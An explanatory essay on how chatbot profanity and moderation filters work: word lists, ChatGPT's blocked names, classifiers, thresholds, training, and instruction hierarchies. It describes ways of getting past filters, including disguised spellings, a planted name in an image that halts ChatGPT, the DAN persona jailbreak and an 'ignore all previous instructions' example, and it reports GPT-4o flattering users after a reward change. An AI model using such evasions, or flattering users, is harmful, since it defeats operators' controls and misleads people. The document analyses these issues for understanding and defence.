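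In January 2016 Coca-Cola tried again with an app that let people add their own text to a GIF and share it as an advertisement. If the text contained a forbidden word, the app deleted it and displayed "something went wrong", according to MediaPost's *Wacky Rules For Coca-Cola Ads*.

Ian Bogost, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked out what was on the list by running an English dictionary through the app and noting which words it refused. RNZ's *Culture jamming, celebrity, and artistic expression* (2016) reported that there were more than three thousand. Veale adds that they included "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Few were offensive on their own, but a user could have combined many of them into a racist insult or an attack on the company.

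Even this list let plenty through. Digiday's *Coca-Cola’s GIF maker is getting trolled on Tumblr* found users sharing Coca-Cola advertisements that read "diarrhea", "divorce" and "benghazi". The company may have added some of these words to the list afterwards, but users had thought of them within days and would have thought of others. Veale concludes that short lists do little and long ones overreach, but Coca-Cola's list overreached and still left obvious gaps.

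Operators generally keep their word lists private because, as Veale points out, anyone who knows which words to avoid can easily get around them. But users can uncover parts of a list by testing words, as Bogost did, because any word the filter blocks must be on it. Even if the error message is vague, a user who typed only "igloo" knows what caused it. Operators can slow this testing by limiting each person's attempts, but they probably shouldn't count on the list staying secret.

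### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), when someone asked who David Mayer was, ChatGPT would begin an answer, stop partway, erase what it had written and display "I'm unable to produce a response." A Reddit post raised the problem on 26 November, and by the following weekend it had become a popular puzzle.

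Users soon found that five other names had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Two of these had a fairly clear history. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. He threatened to sue, and Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, a law professor. He said he had never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

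The other cases are less clear. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted from ChatGPT. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* found no such explanation for Faber or Zittrain, and Zittrain seemed not to know why his name was blocked. Techdirt regarded most of the published reasons as speculation. Suing OpenAI was evidently not enough to get a name blocked, because ChatGPT still wrote the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued the company for defamation.

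Many people online suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, had asked for the name "David Mayer" to be removed. He denied it, and ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" without difficulty. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. By Tuesday 3 December ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names still stopped it.

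The Independent also asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to write the name, and ChatGPT suggested privacy concerns, biased data and a possible fault in its filters. These were probably guesses, because the block was in the ChatGPT product, not the model, and the model had no obvious source of information about it.

#### Why riddles did not help

404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that users could not get ChatGPT to say "David Mayer" even with very convoluted requests, including one that gave the name backwards as "reyam divad" and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left.

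A list that checked only what users typed would have missed that request, because "reyam divad" does not match "David Mayer". Ars Technica attributed the block to a filter on the model's output. Such a filter can catch the name however the user asks for it, because a model that correctly solves a riddle or reverses a string normalises the name, writing it in the spelling the filter looks for.

Matching on the full name also explains why ChatGPT stopped halfway through an answer. ChatGPT displays its reply while the model is still writing it. "David" alone matches nothing, so the filter doesn't act until the last letters of "Mayer" arrive. By then the user has already seen the beginning of the reply, so the product has to erase it.

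Checking the reply defeats disguises in the request, but it is less secure against swearing than the David Mayer case suggests, because the reply can be disguised too. A user who wanted to know about David Mayer needed the model to write about him in the ordinary way. A user who wants a chatbot to swear may be just as pleased with "d4mn", and an output filter that doesn't normalise spelling will let that through.

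#### What the block cost other people

A word list matches strings, and many people can share the same name. Ars Technica estimated that there are hundreds if not thousands of David Mayers. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list, because the name would have ended the chat. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer and found that ChatGPT would not acknowledge it. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to tell apart people who share a name. A word list cannot do this. If OpenAI had wanted to keep ChatGPT from discussing de Rothschild, blocking "David Mayer" would have affected everyone else with that name and still allowed questions about him under the shorter form of his name.

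The block also let strangers interrupt someone else's chat. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type on a picture of a maths equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who had not noticed the name would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

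The filter did damage because ChatGPT ended the chat when its output contained a listed name. The model reads messages, pictures and web pages, and anyone who controls one of these can try to make it write a listed string. If the filter had only masked the name, Goodside's picture would have left a gap in the answer, but the user lost the whole conversation. A profanity filter that ends the session whenever the chatbot writes "damn" would have the same weakness, and a customer could set it off by pasting in an angry email and asking for a summary.

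The block also drew attention to the names it covered. It had stopped ChatGPT from writing "Brian Hood" since about mid-2023, and few people had noticed. But once users began puzzling over "David Mayer", the whole list was in the news within days.

OpenAI has not published the list. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group that accuses ChatGPT of censorship, asked the chatbot several times who Jonathan Turley was and got "I'm unable to produce a response" each time. At least one of the five names was still blocked, then, more than four months after the story broke. The group did not report on the other four, and OpenAI had removed "David Mayer" without announcing it beforehand, so the test doesn't show which names ChatGPT blocks in December 2026.

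## Trained classifiers and where they set the line

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can score a sentence that nobody has written before, while a word list contains only the words somebody thought to add. The classifier is also a little less predictable. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test on comments from German newspapers, found that OpenAI's moderation service sometimes gave slightly different results for the same text. A comment close to the threshold might therefore pass on one try and fail on the next.

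### From examples to a block

The Singapore government runs a small classifier on its own AI services. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, describe how they built it.

1. They collected 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums.
2. They compared the judgements of six language models with those of six people, and had the three models that agreed best with the people label every text.
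3. An existing OpenAI model turned each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
4. They trained a small network to predict the labels from those numbers.

The finished classifier gives each text a score for six categories of harm and an overall "unsafe" score. The overall score contradicts the category scores on about 4% of texts. Training the network takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. A much larger model that Tan and colleagues adapted for comparison did about as well, but took 16 hours to train on a specialised chip.

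Embeddings let a classifier catch an insult that contains no listed word. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot wrote "You have the brains of a footstool." No profanity list would match that. But if the training examples include enough insults about people's intelligence, the sentence's embedding will be similar to theirs, and the classifier should give it a high score.

In the commercial services that *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes, the operator sends a text, gets back a score for each category, and chooses both the threshold and the action. "Your damn sofa is in Leeds" might score 0.9 for vulgarity and 0.02 for hate. A bank could block anything above 0.5 for vulgarity, while a pirate game could ignore that category. Websites can send borderline comments to a human moderator, and Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective service, advises against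 leaving the decision entirely to software. With a chatbot, there is rarely time for a person to check because the user is waiting for an answer.

What a classifier flags depends heavily on its categories. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a Polish classifier that scores "vulgar" separately from "hate", and swearing that targets nobody counts only as vulgar. A classifier without a "vulgar" category may not flag the sofa sentence.

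### Models that read a written policy

The alternative is to give a language model a written policy and ask whether a text breaks it. Google's ShieldGemma works this way. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) explains that its score comes from the probabilities it assigns to answering "Yes" and "No". An operator who wants to allow "damn" but not stronger words can write that into the policy without collecting labelled examples.

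Some of these models reason in writing before they give a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the company's own reasoning model for subjects too subtle for a small classifier, for operators with too few examples to train one, and for cases where a well-explained verdict matters more than a fast one. The model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, adds that developers can read the reasoning, which makes a wrong verdict easier to trace. But according to TechInformed, OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that the model may be too slow and expensive to run on everything.

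*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a reasoning model was about 100 times slower than a small classifier. It also notes that a reasoning model trained for one policy needs a new set of written-out reasoning examples whenever that policy changes. A model that can follow any policy avoids this problem if it follows the new wording correctly.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier with fixed categories can miss violations of rules those categories don't cover. Its test messages broke or obeyed rules drawn from AI laws and guidelines in 13 language settings. On the simplest messages, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 94% of the violations and wrongly flagged 27% of the acceptable messages. OpenAI's omni-moderation, which has fixed categories, caught 1% of the violations. The comparison is uneven because gpt-oss-safeguard received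 the relevant rule with each message, while omni-moderation could not use one. But an operator with an unusual rule would face the same limitation with omni-moderation.

Even with the rule, gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 44% of the violations when Zhao and colleagues tested it on chatbot replies they had deliberately made borderline, though it wrongly flagged almost nothing.

### What the examples leave out

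Either kind of model is most reliable on text similar to its training data. Tan and colleagues trained one version of their classifier only on Singaporean comments and another only on public English datasets. The first averaged an F1 score of 80.3 and the second 45.3, on a scale from 0 to 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. They also give an example in which a chatbot understood a request full of Singaporean slang and produced unsafe text, while OpenAI's moderation service flagged nothing. A chatbot is usually trained on far more varied text than a small classifier, so it may recognize slang that was missing from the classifier's training data.

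A trained filter can also behave much like a word list. AutoMod, a tool the streaming site Twitch offers for filtering live chat, uses machine learning. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent it messages from four collections of hateful and harmless text. At its strictest setting, it caught 22% of the hateful messages, and 89.8% of those it missed contained no profanity. When the researchers replaced the names of groups in 110 missed messages with slurs for the same groups, Twitch blocked all 110. They suspect that Twitch also checks messages against a list of slurs before passing them to AutoMod, so that list may have caused some of the blocks.

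Even large language models used as moderators make more errors when spelling is disguised. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese text with altered characters. Some alterations split a character into its visible parts, and others swapped in similar shapes from other scripts. People shown the altered characters in isolation identified 99% of them. The alterations increased the models' rate of missed harmful text by 6.1 percentage points and their false alarm rate by 4.7 points.

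Wang and colleagues had each model transcribe the characters, interpret the intended message and give a verdict. Some models misread the characters and some misinterpreted the message, but the most common error was a wrong verdict on a correctly recovered message. Many of these errors had little to do with disguise, since the models agreed with the reference labels on only about 65% of the undisguised texts in a smaller, balanced sample. Warning the models that characters might be altered helped very little.

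A filter can also miss something the chatbot understands because the filter lacks context. If a user types a swear word and asks whether it describes the delivery driver, the chatbot can answer "Yes, that's him," and a filter that checks only those three words will find nothing to flag.

### Choosing a threshold

The threshold determines how many good replies an operator loses for each bad one it stops. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 contain forbidden language. The classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 950 bad replies and misses 50. But 1% of the other 999,000 is 9,990, so it also blocks 9,990 good replies. The share of its blocks that are right is

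950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%.

The classifier sounds very accurate, but only about 9% of its blocks are right. It wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable replies, and there are 999 acceptable replies for every bad one.

Raising the threshold reduces both kinds of block. The rates in this table are invented, but they follow the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Bad replies blocked | Bad replies missed | Good replies blocked | Blocks that are right |
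| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 500 | 100 | 83% |

Raising the threshold from medium to high lets through 150 more bad replies and avoids blocking 8,991 good ones. Most shops would probably accept that if the bad replies contain "damn", but if they contain racial slurs, a shop might prefer to stay at medium and block more good replies. This is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each category. The same tradeoff applies to classifiers for dangerous instructions, where the stakes are much higher.

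The result also depends on how common forbidden language is. If a clip of the chatbot swearing spreads online and thousands of people try to make it swear too, perhaps 100,000 of the million replies will be bad. At the medium threshold, the same classifier would then block 95,000 bad replies and 9,000 good ones, so 91% of its blocks would be correct.

Published tests usually contain a much higher share of unsafe text than a real chatbot produces, which makes a filter's flags look more reliable. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports testing a filter on 29,053 chatbot replies in 17 languages, 16.6% of them unsafe. The filter missed 360 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 1,482 safe ones, so about three-quarters of its flags were right. If only one reply in a thousand were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

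Operators choose a threshold using a sample of text, and a poorly chosen sample can make the threshold useless. Górski and colleagues fitted thresholds on a Polish test set in which 97% of the texts were about crime, and their classifier then flagged every safe text as crime. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in jailbreak detectors. One detector's threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, and it came close to that rate on the tidy examples used to set it. On real users' messages, it wrongly flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model it was protecting.

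For some models, changing the threshold has little effect. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a reasoning model whose scores were almost all exactly zero or one, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would change almost no decisions. When the test allowed only 1% false alarms, the model kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful text.

### When people disagree about the label

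No threshold can settle whether a particular use of a word is acceptable. A chatbot may only be quoting someone, as when it summarises an angry email. Friends insult each other as a joke, and some people use slurs for their own group with pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which hate speech labels were more strongly associated with features of African American English than with features of white Americans' English.

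Chance and Chang tested whether moderation systems could tell reclaimed uses of slurs from hostile ones. They used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. One of them, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but the test was hard for it because its makers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

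When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, the model's F1 rose from 45 to 64. The sentence helped less than that gain suggests, because the model gave lower scores to hostile posts as well as reclaimed ones. The effect was much like raising the threshold, which reduces false alarms but risks more misses.

Twitch's rules permit sensitive words in an empowering or affectionate sense when the intent is clear. Shukla and colleagues tested AutoMod on harmless sentences, some of them educational, that contained such words. But AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

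The people who label examples disagree too. Two annotators independently labelled all 980 texts for Wang and colleagues' test, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.33) before they reconciled their answers. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the source of the posts about reclaimed slurs, reviews earlier studies in which the choice of annotators changed the outcome. In one, amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both had received training. In another, models trained on the same texts performed differently depending on the labellers' first language, age and education. A classifier's error rate therefore partly reflects how far its operator agrees with the people who labelled the test.

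A chatbot doesn't belong to any community that could reclaim a slur, so an operator can reasonably stop it from using one in its own voice. Blocking a slur is harder to justify in a customer's message, or in a reply that quotes a customer. An operator who uses the same filter on input and output cannot easily treat these cases differently.

### Retraining on successful attempts

One way to find gaps in a classifier's training examples is to pay people to look for them. Research from 2017 and 2018 had already found that small spelling changes distorted toxicity scores. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to get offensive messages of their choice past a classifier, then retrained it on the messages that got through.

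The first classifier was trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers had to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier rated safe. A message was offensive if it was not okay to send "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Workers could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries at each point, and they saw the classifier's rating after every try. The points were worth no money.

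In each of three rounds, the researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, used most of them for retraining and kept the rest for testing. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

| Round | Average score out of 5 | Messages containing a listed obscenity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.56 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.2% |

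Scores fell because the classifier was retrained. Workers also had to fool the original classifier, but that made almost no difference, because fewer than 1% of their messages in the second and third rounds got past the newer classifier and were caught by the original. Workers in the third round still earned about a third of the available points.

The researchers also asked workers for offensive messages without giving them a classifier to beat, and 18.2% of those messages contained a listed obscenity. Workers who had to get past the classifier quickly stopped using swear words. They used more negation and figurative language, such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

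Retraining on these messages worked better than retraining on the same number of ordinary offensive ones. After three rounds, the classifier had an F1 of 67.6 on successful messages it had not seen, compared with 41.8 for the version retrained on ordinary messages. But it also wrongly flagged more of the Wikipedia comments. It caught 86% of the offensive ones, up from 82%, while the share of its flags that were right fell from 85% to 71%. An operator who retrains only on reported misses could expect a similar trade-off.

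In a final round, workers added 3,000 offensive replies to existing conversations, and their average score rose again, to 2.89. In one conversation, a person says they love to read, and the reply is "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only because of what came before it. A classifier given the whole conversation reached an F1 of 66.4 on this round, compared with 59.0 for one given only the last message.

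### How current filters perform

Most published tests cover hate speech or "unsafe" text in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a filter catches ordinary swearing. Hartmann and colleagues ran one of the largest, sending about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. The table gives their results on two collections of text. Civil Comments contains long comments with explicit abuse, and SBIC contains more implied insults and stereotypes. About half the texts in each were hateful.

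| Service | False alarms, Civil Comments | Misses, Civil Comments | False alarms, SBIC | Misses, SBIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

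Every service missed more on SBIC, where the insults contain fewer telltale words. Google's missed very little explicit abuse, but only because it also flagged more than half of the acceptable comments. Thresholds may explain some of the errors. OpenAI's service judged 67% of the SBIC texts correctly, but it would score a random hateful text above a random acceptable one 81% of the time, so a different threshold might have classified more texts correctly. The services have changed since 2024. OpenAI now offers omni-moderation, and Jigsaw has deprecated Perspective.

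Results vary widely by language. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that OpenAI's service missed about 40% of unsafe prompts in English and 71% in Southeast Asian languages. In Tan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's service had an F1 of 64.0 on Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, but only 7.4 on Tamil. Google's Model Armor and Meta's LlamaGuard 4 scored about 73 on Tamil, higher than they did on Singlish, so a filter that does poorly in one less common language may do well in another.

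Translated test messages can hide such weaknesses. *SingGuard* (2026) compared classifiers' results on a test made largely from translations with their results on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts collected in many languages. WildGuard's F1 fell from 77 on the first to 55 on the second, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard fell from 84 to 52. Zhao and colleagues, however, reported an F1 of 79 for Qwen3Guard on RTP-LX. *SingGuard* used a "loose" setting that flags less text, which may account for much of the difference between the two RTP-LX results.

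Tan and colleagues also tested misspelt text by making five copies of each Singlish message and randomly changing the capitals, punctuation and spelling. The F1 score of OpenAI's service fell from 64.0 to 52.2, while their own classifier's fell only from 87.1 to 85.6. Their classifier had an advantage because they had trained it on Singaporean forum comments, which are full of irregular spelling. F1 does not show whether the extra errors were misses or false alarms.

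Deliberate changes to the text weakened the filter more. Shukla and colleagues altered 50 sensitive words and phrases that Twitch blocked in their normal spelling, using six methods such as adding spaces or punctuation. With some of these alterations, the share Twitch caught fell to 4%. It did much better on a few very common slurs, catching every altered version except the one spelled backwards.

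Normalising text before classifying it repairs some of this damage. When Górski and colleagues did so, their classifier recovered 6.9 points of F1 on disguised text, and disguises changed its output about a third as often as before. Training on disguised examples can also help. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) found that classifiers trained on both plain and disguised Korean generally did better than those trained on only one.

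## The model's own reluctance to swear

Word lists and classifiers check text that already exists, while training influences each word as the model chooses it. Google trusts this training enough to leave its adjustable filters off by default. Failures of training are harder to recognise, because a model that writes "damn" may be doing what its maker intended, whereas a word list that lets a listed word through has failed.

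### Unlikely but not impossible

A model learns swear words from human writing during pretraining, its first stage of training. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) points out that people under stress often swear in that writing. The model therefore learns the situations along with the words. In later training on conversations, people or other models compare possible replies, and the training makes the preferred ones more likely. If they prefer the polite reply in thousands of customer-service chats, the model becomes unlikely to swear in chats like those, even without a list of banned words.

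IBM's Watson computer learned swear words without the second stage. Wilton recounts that in 2011 the IBM researcher Eric Brown fed it the *Urban Dictionary*, an online dictionary of slang, so that it would understand phrases such as "hot mess". Watson began to use a swear word in its answers, and Brown's team added filters to remove the profanity.

Training lowers the probability of a swear word without bringing it to zero. The model gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

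probability of "damn" = e^(score of "damn") ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens.

The number e is about 2.718, and raising it to any power gives a result above zero. Suppose the shop's chatbot has written "Your", and the next word could be "damn". If the score for "damn" changes and every other score stays the same, the chance of "damn" might change like this, using invented numbers.

| Situation | Change in the score of "damn" | Chance of "damn" |
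| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training on conversations | none | 1 in 100 |
| After that training | −7 | about 1 in 109,000 |
| After that training, when the customer has asked for a pirate | −7 + 9 | about 1 in 14 |

Lowering the score by 7 divides the odds by about 1,100. Asking for a pirate multiplies them by about 8,100, which more than cancels the training. Without the pirate, a million replies that reached this point would still contain about nine "damns". Many products would remove those nine because they discard very unlikely tokens before the model picks one. With the pirate, the word has a 1 in 14 chance, which makes it too likely to be discarded.

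Some services let an operator ban particular tokens. The model can still build a banned word from smaller tokens, and the ban also keeps the chatbot from accurately quoting a customer who used that word.

A system prompt changes the same probabilities. An instruction to stay polite becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next word, and because the developer has trained the model to follow such instructions, "damn" becomes even less likely.

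### What changes the odds

The simplest influence on a model's reluctance to swear is a direct request. The maker has trained the model both to be polite and to do what users ask, and a request to swear puts these two tendencies in conflict. DPD's chatbot, for instance, swore after a customer asked it to.

The role a model plays changes which words fit. In the writing that models learn from, pirates and drill sergeants swear more than shop assistants do, so a model that plays a pirate well will sometimes swear. In 2022 and 2023, users shared long prompts that told ChatGPT to play a persona with no restrictions. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". OpenAI has since written into its Model Spec that a persona should not override higher-ranking rules, so a model playing a pirate may swear but still may not explain how to build a weapon.

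Operators also assign roles. A game studio that tells a model to play a foul-tempered pirate makes swearing more likely for every player, perhaps without thinking about it.

Quotation is different because the swear word can be the correct answer. A model that translates an angry email and leaves out the "damn" has translated it badly. A word that has just appeared in a conversation is also more likely to appear again, even if nobody asks for it. Darth Vader's swearing in Fortnite included echoing a player. Under the Model Spec, quoted text, web pages and tool results have no authority by default, so the line "swear at the customer" in an email does not count as an instruction. The line can still affect the tone of a reply, because it is part of the text from which the model computes its probabilities.

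These effects add up in a long conversation. Before each reply, the model processes the earlier text, including the user's casual remarks and its own, so one "damn" from the chatbot makes a second more likely. A ChatGPT conversation can also grow too long for the model to process in full. ChatGPT then drops part of the history, and the user may not know which part. A request for clean language made two hours earlier could be lost this way.

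Instructions can also conflict with each other. OpenAI's ranking determines which party the model should follow, and if both instructions come from the same party, the later one usually takes precedence. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator sets up a maths tutor to give only hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints, just as the shop's chatbot should stay polite. But the model learned to follow this ranking in training, just as it learned to avoid swearing, so an unusual conversation can overcome either tendency.

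### Who may lift the rule

OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 ranked authority in four levels: platform, developer, user and guideline. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 the company renamed the top level "root" and placed it above a separate "system" level, which had previously shared its rank. The examples in this table apply the current order to the furniture shop.

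| Level | Who sets the rule | Who can lift it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody, in any conversation | No help with building a bomb |
| System | OpenAI | Neither operators nor users | An extra restriction that OpenAI adds to one product |
| Developer | The operator | The operator | "Keep every reply polite" |
| User | The user | The user or the operator | "Please don't swear at me" |
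| Guideline | OpenAI | The operator, the user or the context | Avoid swearing |

OpenAI also writes some defaults at the user level, including those on truthfulness and objectivity. A user can change these only with an explicit instruction because, as OpenAI explains, a model's stance on facts should not change with the mood of a conversation. Hints can be enough to override a guideline, which is why the request for a realistic pirate works even though the user never mentions swearing.

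OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as possible at the guideline level, to give users freedom and avoid being paternalistic. It treats insults in much the same way. A user who asks for a roast, meaning a string of comic insults about themselves, should generally get one, because the request outranks the policy against abuse. Somebody who posts a screenshot of ChatGPT mocking them on request has therefore not bypassed a filter.

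Anthropic takes a different approach with a similar result. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, lists crude language and profanity among the things a user may turn on by asking. An operator can withhold that choice. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect an operator's reasonable product decisions, such as a ban on the word "damn", without demanding a justification.

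In their constitution, Askell and colleagues generally favour judgement over strict rules. They grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate, and they would keep rules where mistakes would be very serious. Mistakes about swearing rarely are. They also worry that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behaviour more broadly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when it doesn't serve the person, might come to act as though protecting itself mattered more than helping. A model trained never to swear might similarly become stiff with a novelist who needs a believable dockworker, although the constitution does not use that example.

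A default against swearing suits people who use a general assistant for many purposes, but it gives the shop little protection. If the shop's system prompt doesn't mention language, the only rule against "damn" is one that any customer may lift. Adding "do not swear, even if the customer asks" creates a rule that customers are not allowed to override, although the model may still not comply.

### Whose rule was broken?

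When a screenshot of a chatbot swearing spreads, people tend to assume that someone got past a filter. One can check by asking whose rule the reply broke and whether the person who prompted it was allowed to lift that rule.

| What happened | Rule broken | Bypass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ChatGPT user asks for a realistic pirate, who says "damn" | None | No |
| A customer gets a "damn" from a shop whose system prompt forbids swearing | The operator's | Yes |
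| A customer asks for a "damn" from a shop whose system prompt doesn't mention swearing | None that the model received | Only if the shop meant to block it |
| A user asks for clean language, and the chatbot swears anyway | The user's | No, but the model made a mistake |

By this test, some celebrated bypasses only change a default that users are allowed to change. Getting the pirate to say "damn" took no more skill than asking for an answer in French. But the shop's system prompt forbids swearing, so its chatbot's swearing is a real failure, even if the customer typed the same words as the ChatGPT user.

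The third case is awkward and probably common. A shop may assume its chatbot won't swear and never write that down. The shop would then consider the "damn" a bypass, even though the model followed every instruction it had. DPD's case depends partly on what the company had put in its system prompt. Outsiders can look up a maker's published defaults but normally can't see the operator's instructions, so they often have to guess which row of the table a screenshot belongs in.

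The test also works less well when context, rather than a request, has lifted the default against swearing. A pirate character is an easy case. It is harder to say how many casual remarks a user must make before swearing back becomes appropriate, and reasonable people could disagree about the same chat.

### ChatGPT swears first

That difficulty arose in practice in August 2026, when users reported that ChatGPT was swearing without being asked. Graham Barlow, TechRadar's senior editor for AI, was chatting with it about the Netflix series *Jujutsu Kaisen* when it used the f-word to stress how awful a character's actions were. According to TechRadar, colleagues had noticed similar behaviour, and a quick search found two Reddit threads about it.

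Barlow thought ChatGPT might have matched his tone and eventually used the f-word because he had been talking informally and had expressed strong dislike of some of the characters. He noted that OpenAI had updated the Model Spec that week, and that the spec made avoiding profanity a guideline, which context can override. He also pointed to earlier updates meant to make ChatGPT more conversational and better at adapting to context. He didn't know whether OpenAI had deliberately made it more likely to swear.

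The guideline may explain why ChatGPT was free to swear in that chat, but not why people noticed the swearing in August, because the rule and its pirate example were already in the February 2025 version, eighteen months earlier. In its notes on the update of 18 August 2026, OpenAI mentions teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance, a new section on being clear about capabilities, and "a few other small changes and copy edits", but not swearing.

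A change in the models seems more likely. OpenAI adjusted the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in January to adapt its tone better, and in May it made GPT-5.5 Instant "more natural in everyday conversations". The new model for free users that Hi-News.ru noted is another candidate. Such changes can have unplanned effects. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, which the Model Spec discourages. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, quote OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

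The accounts of ChatGPT swearing in August don't show how often it swore, whether it swore more than in July, or whether the people affected were using the same model. "Unprompted" is a little strong for Barlow's chat, since he had already written "God damn". Under OpenAI's rules, that remark and the general tone could count as context that lifts the guideline. Swearing at someone who had written formally throughout would be harder to defend as a permitted change.

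Barlow liked the new manner, though he doubted that everyone would. Under OpenAI's rules, a user who objects can ask ChatGPT to stop, and that explicit request outranks the guideline and any hint from the conversation.

### How closely models follow their makers' rules

A model may not behave the way its maker's published rules intend. OpenAI gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a new version of the spec or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. For example, a model trained mostly on office conversations might learn to be polite in offices but not learn much about being polite in games.

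In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues measured the gap using 118 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and the rules Google researchers wrote in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow.

1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 invented situations that would test the statement and wrote prompts for them.
2. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all, chosen to cover a range of quality scores. They checked a small random sample by hand.
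3. Each of 16 models answered the prompts.
4. A judge, which was also a language model, read the statement and the answer and decided whether the answer complied.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on its own maker's rules, scoring 84%. GPT-4.1 scored 74% on OpenAI's rules in the paper's results, though the introduction gives 79%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 64%. GPT-4.1 complied less often than the older GPT-4o.

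GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts to probe the rules, and most people's requests don't come close to testing them, so these figures do not mean that Claude broke its rules in one out of six ordinary conversations. The judges also disagreed. Gemini was relatively lenient and GPT-4.1 relatively harsh, and each slightly favoured its own answers when applying its own maker's rules. Some statements were worded so loosely that a judge could fail an answer that respected their purpose.

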